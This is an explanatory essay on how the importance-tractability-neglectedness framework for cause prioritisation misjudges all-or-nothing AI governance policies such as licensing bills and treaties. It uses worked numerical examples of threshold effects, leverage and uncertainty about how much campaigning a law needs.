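# Cause prioritisation for all-or-nothing policies in AI governance

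## What do importance, tractability and neglectedness measure, and which policies are all-or-nothing?

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to decide which should get more money or work. Foundations do it when they choose what to fund, and some people do it when they choose a career. A common method, especially within effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good), rates each problem on three factors. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort it already gets. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the good that one more unit of resources would do.

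Rating causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness suits problems that can be solved gradually. A charity that buys another thousand bed nets protects more people from malaria. Laws and treaties don't work this way. A bill with nine tenths of the votes it needs doesn't pass, and a treaty that binds every country except the one that matters may achieve very little. Many current proposals for governing AI are all-or-nothing in this sense, so a funder who rates them by these three factors needs to know what the factors measure and what assumptions they rest on.

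### From policy victories to percentages

The framework began as a way of choosing among policies. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (named for the initials of the three factors), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it around 2013. GiveWell was then exploring whether to fund policy work in the United States. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Karnofsky used the policy "victory" as his unit. A victory could be small, medium or large, and could mean blocking a bad change as well as winning a good one. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a victory. Tractability was the prospect of achieving one, given how entrenched the status quo was. The third factor was crowdedness, the reverse of neglectedness, which covered how much of the existing advocacy pushed for similar goals and whether it left gaps.

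He did not claim much precision. He thought he could distinguish an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one, and could identify areas where a window of opportunity seemed to be opening and crowded areas stuck in stalemate. The rest fell somewhere in between. He also noticed that the factors overlap, because assessing a large victory requires some idea of what is politically possible.

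Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a formula from a different starting point, the funding of research. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models a problem as having a threshold D. The complete solution arrives once total effort reaches D. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) derives the value of an extra dollar when the funder has beliefs about D but does not know it. Under the paper's assumptions, that value is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending on the problem so far, and k is a constant that reflects the chance of success. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce Karnofsky's factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they were robust.

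The version that most people meet today measures progress as a percentage of a problem solved. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, publishes it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. An earlier edition scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records the switch to a number, the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. This is 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. Percentages apply more widely than victories, since they can measure progress from bed nets and vaccines as well as from laws. But they also imply steady progress, which neither Karnofsky's victories nor Cotton-Barratt's thresholds did.

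GiveWell's project grew into a separate funder, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and has given away more than $4 billion. Its current wording, in *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), is informal again. Coefficient Giving considers how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, whether the issue already gets adequate attention and resources, and whether philanthropic money can contribute to significant progress. It treats the answers as proxies for cost-effectiveness. Over the past decade it has put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability because, as Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving writes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the windows of opportunity that make a problem tractable open and close unexpectedly. For example, the funder began to support campaigners for denser housing in 2015, when politicians did not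 treat zoning reform as a priority, and California has since legalised blocks of flats near frequent public transport. This illustrates how a law's tractability score can stay low for years and then jump, although a success chosen by the funder itself is weak evidence about campaigns in general.

### The three ratios and how they cancel

The formal version consists of three ratios, which Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes out in words:

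- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra units of resources

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra unit of resources, which is what the funder wanted to know. In a talk called *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) conceded that the step is mathematically trivial. He had added the cancelling terms because he found the separate factors easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

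In a hypothetical example, eliminating a disease would give the world 50,000 extra years of healthy life, so removing each percentage point of the disease is worth 500 years. Funders currently spend $20 million on it, and a 1 per cent increase in spending would remove a further 0.1 percentage points. An extra $100,000 would increase spending by 0.5 per cent and so add 500 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 25 years of healthy life.

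If total spending rises to $40 million while importance and tractability stay fixed, the same $100,000 is an increase of only 0.25 per cent and buys 12.5 years. At $80 million it buys 6.25 years. These diminishing returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of the disease (about 7 percentage points here), although the first doubling costs $20 million and the next costs $40 million.

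The pattern does not depend on the numbers chosen. As MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, logarithmic returns are the case in which tractability, on this definition, stays constant as spending grows. The terms cancel by arithmetic alone, whatever the returns. The assumption of logarithmic returns enters when someone makes a single estimate of tractability for a whole problem, then infers the effect of crowding from how much others have already spent. This shortcut makes the framework quick to use, but it also causes problems when the framework is applied to laws and treaties.

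80,000 Hours converts the ratios into points, two for each factor of ten, so that scores add up instead of multiplying. About $300 billion a year goes to global health and less than $100 million to work on factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of 4 points between two problems, a hundredfold difference, but regards a gap of 3 or less as roughly a close call. An error that doubled or halved the estimated good per dollar of work on an AI treaty would move its score by only about 0.6 points, so a flaw in the framework should change where anyone's money goes only if it causes much larger errors than that or gets the sign wrong.

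### Expected value, margins and counterfactuals

Nobody knows in advance whether a campaign for a law will win, so the good done in these ratios has to be expected good, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a law would do 1,000 units of good and a campaign raises its chance of passing from 20 to 22 per cent. The campaign is worth 20 units in expectation, even though the country will get either the whole law or none of it. 80,000 Hours scores problems on this basis. It counts a 10 per cent chance of solving an entire problem the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction in the problem, and calls this a good approximation while granting that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally. The framework's best defence in the case of all-or-nothing policies is that a campaign can slightly raise a law's chance of passing even if the law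 can't be passed in part.

The marginal return is the extra good that the next unit of resources does, and the average return is all the good divided by all the resources. The two differ whenever some of the work is easier than the rest. Cotton-Barratt remarks that the first book on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) matters much more than the 101st. He uses the distinction to separate two senses of "priority". Climate change may deserve a very large share of the world's total spending and still be a poor choice for one more donor if others already spend a great deal on it. MacAskill and colleagues define leverage as the marginal return divided by the average return over the whole problem. Leverage above 1 means that easier-than-average work remains.

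In a counterfactual comparison, the effect of an action is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. Cotton-Barratt argued that if research doesn't find a solution now, it will usually find one later, so extra money mostly brings the solution forward. If the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion power in the year when a solution would arrive, one more dollar brings it forward by one five-billionth of a year. He assumed that fusion would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there was an even chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. On these illustrative figures, he valued an extra dollar at about $22. The same reasoning applies to legislation. If Congress would have passed a law two years later anyway, the campaign that hastened it is responsible for only two years of the law's benefits.

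### Four return curves

A return curve plots the share of a problem solved against the resources spent on it. The table gives four curves with invented numbers. In every row, 100 units of spending solve the whole problem, so the average return is one percentage point per unit. The last two columns can therefore also be read as leverage.

| Returns | Solved after 25 units | After 50 | After 75 | After 100 | Gain from the 11th unit | Gain from the 76th unit |
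|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 50% | 71% | 87% | 100% | 1.54 points | 0.58 points |
| Constant | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Increasing | 6% | 25% | 56% | 100% | 0.21 points | 1.51 points |
| Step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

A health charity gets diminishing returns if it sends bed nets to the worst-affected villages first and to less affected ones later. Returns are constant where each unit of work resembles the last, as with equal grants of cash to equally poor households. They increase where early spending makes later spending more productive, as when a laboratory has to be built before its staff can run experiments. If success takes 100 units of work, the step curve stays at zero through the 99th unit and rises to its full value at the hundredth. Cotton-Barratt's research problem has this curve for someone who knows the value of D.

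80,000 Hours holds that returns usually diminish across problem areas, most likely logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. It allows that increasing returns may be common inside a single organisation. Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* explains how a whole field could have logarithmic returns. The field contains many separate problems, each with its own threshold, and their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the size of the benefits. If people work through the easier problems first, each doubling of total resources brings in roughly the same benefit, and the steps from individual problems add up to a smooth curve.

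He mentions lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one field of this kind, but he excludes fields in which one success is much larger than the next biggest, because returns then jump when that success arrives. A foundation that backs fifty modest reforms can reasonably treat its results as a smooth curve, but the argument doesn't justify doing so if the foundation thinks that a single AI treaty would do more good than everything else in the field combined.

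### Treaties, licences and three kinds of discreteness

A binding treaty is an agreement that creates obligations under international law, but only for the states that consent to it. Many treaties come into force only after a set number of governments have ratified them. A licensing regime bars anyone from training or releasing an AI model without a regulator's prior approval, so voluntary testing does not count as licensing. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models but explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

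Licensing is nonetheless before the US Congress in December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Representative Pramila Jayapal has released a framework, not yet a bill, that would license the companies themselves (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The Associated Press found several bills and drafts in circulation and no clear consensus on which ideas could become law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). It also reported that many AI company leaders now see a crucial role for governments around the world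 in supervising development, though what they would accept in practice is unclear.

Policies like these can be all-or-nothing in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is adoption, because a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't. The support a bill needs to pass is its adoption threshold. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate to end debate, and Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A campaign that raised support for a licensing bill from 56 votes to 59 would not change the law, though it would change the politics a good deal. Sponsors can weaken a bill until enough senators accept it, but the weaker bill is a different policy with its own threshold and benefits. Karnofsky's talk of smaller and larger victories describes that situation better than a percentage of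 one problem does.

A policy can also pass but fail to work because it binds too few of the actors who matter. Its participation threshold is the set or share of actors it must bind to have its intended effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five countries could host the training of the most dangerous models and that a treaty comes into force once three of them ratify it. With only three or four members, a developer can still move to a country outside the treaty, so nearly all the benefit may depend on the fifth country joining. National licensing has the same weakness, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar also call for international agreements to stop the development of superintelligence abroad. Other rules have no meaningful participation threshold. A duty to report accidents yields useful information from the first company it covers, and each further company may add as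 much as the last, or somewhat less.

Some policy designs also compete with each other. American lawmakers disagree about whether federal rules on AI should be a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of the most advanced models, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. Representative Ted Lieu, who is drafting a bill with a floor, would reject a federal ceiling, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress cannot enact both a floor and a ceiling for the same obligation, so money that helps one design tends to lower the chances of the other. The good that a campaign does therefore depends on what its bill displaces as well as on whether the bill passes. If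 the displaced design was better, a successful campaign has done harm, however important, tractable and neglected the problem looked. Other proposals are compatible, and a single statute could require companies both to report incidents and to maintain the ability to shut down their systems.

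## How does the framework misjudge a policy that yields nothing until a known threshold?

Suppose that a licensing law takes exactly 100 units of campaigning to pass, that everyone knows this, and that campaigners have done 40 units so far. The law would do 1,000 units of good and a defeated bill would do none, so returns follow a step curve, with all the good arriving at the hundredth unit. These numbers are invented, as are those in all the worked examples below. Real campaigns seldom have a known threshold, but assuming one shows how a threshold affects the three factors before uncertainty complicates matters.

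If a funder measures all three factors exactly, their product is correct. Importance is 10 units of good per percentage point, if the funder spreads the law's value evenly over the whole problem. At 40 units, one more unit is a 2.5 per cent increase, so neglectedness is 2.5. That increase solves none of the problem, so tractability is zero and the product is 10 × 0 × 2.5 = 0. At 99 units, one more unit is an increase of about 1.01 per cent and solves everything, so neglectedness is about 1.01, tractability is 99 and the product is 10 × 99 × 1.01 ≈ 1,000.

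Funders rarely measure tractability in this way. 80,000 Hours asks what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve, which in effect assumes that every part of the doubling contributes equally. Doubling 40 units gives only 80 and solves nothing, but doubling 50 gives 100 and solves the whole problem. At 50 units, the estimate for the next unit therefore jumps to 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, even though that unit still achieves nothing.

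| Units already spent | Good done by the next unit | Estimate from the doubling question | Good per unit for a funder who pays for all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 1,000 |

After the halfway point, the estimate falls as the campaign gets closer to winning, because tractability stays at its maximum while neglectedness keeps shrinking. But for a funder who could pay for everything that remains, the campaign keeps becoming a better buy. At 99 units the estimate is about a hundredth of the true value, an error of 4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

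The doubling question is inaccurate for smooth curves too, but much less so. A commenter on the EA Forum essay *Against neglectedness* imagines villagers who each receive $2,000 in cash and a donor who could give each of them $1,000 more. The extra money would raise each villager's benefit from 9 units to 12, a gain of 3. Doubling the payments to $4,000 would raise it to 14, a gain of 5, so the estimate for half that increase would be 2.5. This is one sixth too low, which wouldn't be enough to change anyone's priorities.

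### Clustered value

*Against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value problems" for cases in which progress does little or no good until the last piece is in place. Its examples include making advanced AI safe, if any flaw in the design could be disastrous, and developing a vaccine or cold fusion. In a distributed value problem, the benefits arrive along the way, and most problems lie between these extremes. The essay also counts eradicating a disease as a clustered value problem, but it seems to belong near the middle, since every infection prevented helps someone. A bill that needs a fixed number of votes is close to the clustered end.

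When value is clustered, each percentage point does no good except the last, which does an enormous amount. The essay recommends using the average instead, as in the importance figure of 10 above. It also argues that diminishing returns hardly matter in these cases. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every unit of work is equally valuable.

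That is correct for a single funder who is deciding whether to pay for all 100 units, each of which is credited with an equal share of the result. For anyone else, the value of a unit depends on what other people do later. If others will supply exactly 99 units, one more decides the outcome and is worth the full 1,000, whether it comes early or late. If they will stop at 60, an extra unit is worth nothing. If they will supply whatever is missing, it saves them some work or brings the law forward. The value of a contribution to an all-or-nothing campaign therefore depends on how much others will have spent by the end, while neglectedness measures how much they have spent so far.

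Past spending is an unreliable guide even without a threshold. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that people use "neglected" in several senses. Some mean that extra resources would fund promising work that would otherwise not happen. Others mean that they care about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars go to it. The last two are easier to measure, but Oesterheld argues that they matter only as proxies for the first. He adds that the first is hard to infer from them because return curves differ in both scale and shape.

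Scale matters because $10 million might be most of what a state bill needs but a tiny part of what a worldwide treaty needs. *Against neglectedness* makes the same point by comparing a robust system of global governance with the elimination of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Global governance involves far more work, so its returns should diminish much more slowly. The shape of the returns curve also matters, and the table above shows what can happen when a funder assumes a smooth curve but the real one is a step.

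### Policies that nobody has worked on

The formula gives no definite value for a policy that has received no resources, because it multiplies zero by infinity. Any addition to zero is an infinite percentage increase, so neglectedness is infinite. Tractability is zero, because any progress divided by an infinite increase is zero. Yet the policy may be easy to assess directly. If the first unit of work on a new treaty solves half a percentage point of a problem, and each point is worth 10 units of good, that unit of work does 5 units of good.

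*Against neglectedness* treats the division by zero as a fatal flaw. A commenter replies that this is not a problem in practice, since most people add a small amount to a much larger existing effort. Where no effort exists yet, a funder can measure the increase in dollars instead of percentages and keep the rest of the model unchanged. This works, but the calculation is then importance multiplied by progress per dollar, with no separate factor for neglectedness.

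The reply also doesn't help with policies that have received almost nothing. Suppose a funder can't tell whether earlier work on a new licensing design cost $1,000 or $10,000. If the tractability estimate stays the same, using the smaller figure makes the design count as ten times as neglected and adds 2 points to its score, even though the next $100,000 would pay for much the same legal drafting either way.

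Being the first to work on a problem also has disadvantages. According to *A cause can be too neglected*, another forum essay, newcomers have no earlier research to build on. They usually have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and win support from people who have never heard of the problem. The author once thought it was an advantage that seemingly nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but later saw it as a disadvantage too. The essay calls this a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh. Still, the difficulty of starting out is one reason early work may achieve less than later work.

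### Progress that speeds up

A campaign might follow the earlier curve of increasing returns, X = W²/100, where X is the percentage of the problem solved and W is the number of units spent. The slope, dX/dW = W/50, gives the progress from one more unit, which is 0.2 percentage points at W = 10 and 1 point at W = 50.

| | W = 10 | W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness (percentage increase from one unit) | 10 | 2 |
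| Tractability (points solved per 1 per cent increase) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Tractability × neglectedness (points solved by one unit) | 0.2 | 1 |

Suppose two equally valuable campaigns follow this curve, and one has had 10 units while the other has had 50. An extra unit achieves five times as much in the campaign that has had 50, but neglectedness alone favours the one that has had 10 by a factor of five. A funder who assumes that both are equally tractable will therefore choose the wrong campaign and misjudge the relative value of an extra unit by a factor of 25. That is 2.8 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, just inside the range it treats as roughly a close call. If the curve is a step instead, the error can be far larger.

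The product in the last row is still right in both columns, and the usual defence of the framework rests on this. The formula reduces to good done per extra dollar and so "remains true by definition no matter what", as the discussion under *A cause can be too neglected* puts it. On this view, the mistake is to score the factors separately by rule of thumb, and tractability should rise if crowding makes further work more productive. Even the doubling question ranks the two campaigns correctly if the funder asks it separately for each. Doubling from 10 units solves another 3 per cent of the problem and doubling from 50 solves another 75 per cent, which gives estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points per unit.

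*Against neglectedness* objects that an identity of this kind is empty, because multiplying and dividing good per dollar by the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones* would also leave the answer unchanged. A commenter defends the split on the same practical grounds as Cotton-Barratt, giving the example of two health programmes that do similar amounts of good but differ greatly in how much extra money they can use.

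Funders may not keep to the exact definitions. Oesterheld accepts that the product of the factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but says that the factors then stop being heuristics and that people probably don't use them this way. *Against neglectedness* criticises the 80,000 Hours profile of climate change for listing $8 billion a year of US government spending as an argument against working on the problem. A commenter speaking for 80,000 Hours replied that its overall judgements already allowed for such difficulties. The commenter thought these difficulties probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change but did not reverse their order.

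The defence shows that the formula contains no mathematical error, but it is much less helpful to anyone who wants to use the formula to rank an all-or-nothing policy. To give the licensing campaign its correct tractability at 40 units, a funder must already know that the next unit will achieve nothing, which is what the funder was using the formula to find out.

Even the correct value for the next unit can mislead. When 40 units have been committed, that value is zero, which seems to favour giving the money to something else, but a funder with 60 units to spend could secure the whole law. The formula accounts for this if the funder measures all three factors over the entire grant. Sixty units increase funding by 150 per cent and solve 100 percentage points of the problem, so tractability is 0.67, and the product is 10 × 0.67 × 2.5, or about 16.7 units of good per unit spent. For a grant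 of 59 units, however, tractability is zero, so the policy's score depends on the size of the grant and a ranking of causes cannot list a single score for it.

### Replacing neglectedness with leverage

MacAskill and colleagues observe that, intuitively, low existing spending counts in a problem's favour only if returns diminish. In their example of constant returns, X = W, the usual definition makes tractability proportional to W, so the problem appears to become more tractable as people spend more on it. They propose a different split, which uses the total work needed instead of the work done so far.

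Let W₀ be the work needed for a complete solution and X₀ the value of X at that point. Average progress per unit is X₀/W₀. Multiplying and dividing the marginal progress by this average gives

dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × [(dX/dW) ÷ (X₀/W₀)]

X₀/W₀ measures how easy the problem is overall, and the expression in square brackets is leverage. In the example of accelerating progress, X₀ and W₀ are both 100, so average progress is 1 point per unit and leverage is W/50. Leverage is therefore 0.2 at 10 units, 1 at 50 and 2 at 100. The campaigns are equally easy overall, but the crowded one has five times the leverage, so a funder who compares these two factors will rank them correctly. With constant returns, leverage is 1 at every level of spending, including zero, where neglectedness is undefined.

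For the licensing law, leverage is 0 at 40 units and 100 for the final unit. These numbers are correct, but a funder can calculate them only by already knowing the return curve. Leverage is useful because it makes the funder consider whether the next piece of work is easier or harder than average, which matters more than how much others have spent. However, the funder also needs an estimate of the total work required, which is seldom available for a treaty.

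### Treaties as solutions to problems

The three-factor framework rates problems, but a treaty is only one possible solution to a problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, also a forum essay, argues that funders should consider how much money each solution receives. It notes that 80,000 Hours itself illustrated neglectedness with the mass immunisation of children, which is a solution to disease. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that amount goes towards feeding people if a war causes a nuclear winter.

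A funder can sometimes dismiss a problem without studying its solutions, for instance because other people are certain to solve it anyway. But to estimate how much good more money would do, the funder has to assume some use for it, and the sensible choice is the best use known. A claim that AI governance is a better cause than global health therefore compares the best known projects in each. If someone designs a better treaty, the ranking may change even though the problems are the same.

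Suppose the world spends $500 million a year on reducing the dangers of advanced AI, including $2 million on one proposed treaty. An extra $100,000 would increase spending on the whole problem by 0.02 per cent and spending on the treaty by 5 per cent. Either figure is usable if importance and tractability are assessed for the same thing, whether that is the problem or the treaty. A funder who combines the importance and tractability of the whole problem with the neglectedness of the treaty inflates the estimate 250-fold, or by nearly 5 points. The mistake is easy to make because an advocate can truthfully say that AI risk is enormous and that almost nobody works on the treaty.

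Whether a threshold appears also depends on whether the framework is applied to a problem or a solution. Work on the dangers of AI may have smooth returns as a field, for the reasons Cotton-Barratt gave, even if a single treaty within it does not. A funder who applies the field's tractability estimate to the treaty is assuming that the treaty has no threshold.

Rating solutions individually is also difficult, because there are more solutions than problems and nobody has thought of some of them yet. Spending on them is easy to misjudge. The essay describes rainforest protection as neglected, for instance, but a commenter replies that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Another commenter warns that if many people work on a problem and ignore one solution, they may have good reasons. A third regards causes as clusters of solutions, grouped to suit the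 decision. Broad clusters are useful to someone planning a career over decades, since the best solution is likely to change in that time. By the same reasoning, a funder choosing which bill to support this year should compare the individual bills.

### Low-hanging fruit and institutional change

Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that if the usual shortcuts undervalue policies with thresholds, a movement that relies on them may overlook institutional change. He defines systemic interventions as those with increasing marginal returns at some large scale of spending. He suggests that institutions are hard to change but may do so once enough people push for it. Effective altruists often assume that returns diminish, so they advise donors to pick the "low-hanging fruit", the easiest opportunities to do good. A systemic intervention is by definition not low-hanging fruit,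 however much good it would eventually do.

Broi illustrates the danger with two donors, Alice and Bob, who each choose between two interventions. One has diminishing returns, and does 0.6 units of good if one donor supports it and 1 unit if both do. The other is systemic, and does 2 units of good if both support it but nothing if only one does. Alice does best to support whichever intervention Bob supports, because the total is then 1 instead of 0.6 if he chose the one with diminishing returns, and 2 if he chose the systemic one. But if both look only at what a single contribution would achieve, they will value the systemic intervention at zero and may never discuss it.

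An earlier critic, Dietz, used a similar game to argue that effective altruists fail to cooperate because each considers only the effects of their own actions. Broi doubts this, since people who want to do the most good have good reason to talk to each other. He instead blames the way they assess their options. If they assume that returns always diminish, they have no reason to save up for a larger effort, and little reason to coordinate beyond making sure they don't all fund the same thing.

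Easy gains can also make the larger change harder to achieve. Broi cites the worry that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the poor people best able to lobby the government turn to the charity instead, and pressure for reform weakens. Voluntary testing of AI models might weaken support for compulsory licensing in the same way. It might equally build the expertise a regulator would need, so we have to check in each case whether the easy gain helps or hinders the larger change.

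Broi presents all this as a possibility. He does not claim that an effective systemic intervention is available, and he admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find. He also says that critics have yet to show how far the assumption of diminishing returns shapes what effective altruists fund. There is some evidence against such an influence. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, listed legal and legislative work as a high priority when he wrote, and Coefficient Giving supported housing reform long before it was popular. The charge of bias is therefore stronger against quick comparisons of causes than against funders who study particular policies. Broi's largest concession is that when funders don't know where the threshold lies, as is usually the case, each extra unit of effort may add less to the chance of success than the one before. Expected returns would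 then diminish even though the actual result is all or nothing.

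## Does uncertainty about the threshold restore the framework?

Funders almost never know how much campaigning a law will take. Broi conceded that this ignorance could make expected returns diminish even when the result is all or nothing, and Cotton-Barratt had already worked out how. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each extra dollar has a small chance of being the one that reaches it, so the expected return rises gradually with spending instead of jumping at a single point. Under his assumptions it rises logarithmically, as the three-factor framework requires, but those assumptions suit some stages of a campaign much better than others.

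### From a step to a logarithm

Cotton-Barratt had in mind one-off problems that don't closely resemble any others, such as building an economic fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved claim about prime numbers. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* adds that attempts at systemic change, such as political lobbying, might also belong in this category. Giving every child a laptop does not, because we can estimate the total cost from the cost of the first thousand laptops.

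The difficulty D is the total spending needed to solve the whole problem. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test of whether a funder is ignorant enough about D for the model to apply. The funder passes if there is no figure X for which they are more than 30 per cent confident that D lies between X and 10X. Beliefs that pass this test are spread over several orders of magnitude. He approximates them as log-uniform between x, the lowest plausible difficulty, and y, the highest, so that every doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. Real beliefs would have a peak rather than being flat on a log scale, but in his illustration the flat approximation is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

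The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

P(z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve gives the chance that one more dollar solves the problem:

1 ÷ [z × ln(y/x)]

This is the chance as it looks before anyone starts work. If people have already spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z. The plausible range shrinks to the part between z and y, and the chance from one more dollar rises to

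1 ÷ [z × ln(y/z)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a licensing law would take between $10 million and $10 billion of campaigning, and that campaigners have spent $100 million without success. Before they started, they had a one in three chance of winning by this point and a 0.14 per cent chance of winning with the next million dollars. Now that the first $100 million has failed, the chance of winning with the next million is 0.22 per cent. If the law would do 1,000 units of good, that million is worth about 2.2 units in expectation. If the threshold were known, it would be worth either nothing or all 1,000 units.

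| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.4% | 10% |
| $100 million | 0.22% | 15% |
| $1 billion | 0.043% | 30% |
| $5 billion | 0.029% | 100% |

Between the first row and the third, spending grows a hundredfold and the chance of success added by the next million falls about thirtyfold. A funder who assumed constant tractability would have predicted a hundredfold fall. That prediction is off by a factor of about three, which is a small error by the standards of the 80,000 Hours scale.

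The last column rises only because the example assumes that $10 billion would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. One more dollar then has a chance α/z of succeeding, where α is a constant, and doubling the spending is as likely to succeed after a long run of failures as at the start. This matches the framework's assumption of constant tractability exactly. Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier argued for a Pareto distribution in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). According to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were predicting when people would know how much progress remained, which should come well before the technology itself. Cotton-Barratt leans towards the box for practical work because an upper limit is easier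 for a funder to guess than α.

He admits that the formula looks absurd over short periods, since another $100 won't produce a fusion reactor today. But a funder's decision depends on how the money affects eventual success, and he thinks the period when success is plainly out of reach matters much less for that.

### Point estimates of difficulty

The width of the range matters a great deal. If campaigners who had spent $100 million knew that D lay between $80 million and $200 million, the next million would have a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding, more than six times the earlier figure. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse (writing as finm, 2024) warns about the extreme case, in which a funder replaces the whole range with a single best guess.

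Moorhouse's z₀ is the total that the rest of the world will eventually spend, whereas Cotton-Barratt counts what it has spent so far. If a funder raises the total to z₁, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the increase in the chance of success as ln(z₁/z₀) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose others will spend $100 million on a law, a funder can add $20 million, and the funder's best guess is that the law needs $110 million. Taken literally, that guess means the grant is certain to make the difference. If the funder knows only that the law needs between $10 million and $10 billion, the grant raises the chance of success by 2.6 percentage points, so the point estimate overstates its effect almost fortyfold. With a range of $80 million to $200 million, the gain is 20 percentage points.

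Moorhouse doubts that anyone makes this mistake explicitly. He worries about a common style of appeal, in which people claim that the world is not on track to solve some enormous problem but that one focused push would probably be enough. He recommends "moderate fatalism" instead, in which contributors accept that they probably won't make the difference but may still find the small chance of doing so well worth their effort.

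In a comment on Moorhouse's essay, Cotton-Barratt replied that point estimates can also make work look less valuable than it is. If the funder's best guess had been $500 million, the $20 million grant would have seemed useless, but under the wide range it still adds 2.6 points. The direction of the error depends on whether the guess is above or below the planned total. Advocates have a reason to prefer guesses that the planned total would just reach, so overstatement may be more common in fundraising, though neither writer offers data on this. When Cotton-Barratt repeated his point that extra work often just makes a solution arrive sooner, Moorhouse agreed and explained that he had assumed a solution was needed by some date.

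Uncertainty can also mislead if importance and tractability are linked. Moorhouse imagines a sealed box that is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. Multiplying the average prize by the average chance of success gives a value of about $250 for an hour spent on the puzzle. The hour is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. A funder who doesn't know whether Congress will take up a strict licensing bill or a weak one could make the same mistake if the strict bill would do far more good but is far less likely to pass.

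### Why tractability might hardly vary

Tractability in the box model is p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. Cotton-Barratt points out that the logarithm reduces the effect of disagreements about difficulty. Someone who sees an even chance of success within a thousand times the work done so far gets a tractability of about 0.07. Someone more hopeful, who sees a two-thirds chance within a hundred times the work, gets about 0.14, so their estimates of the value of an extra dollar differ by only a factor of two. In the licensing example, raising the upper limit from $10 billion to $100 billion cuts the chance of success from the next $1 million by only a third.

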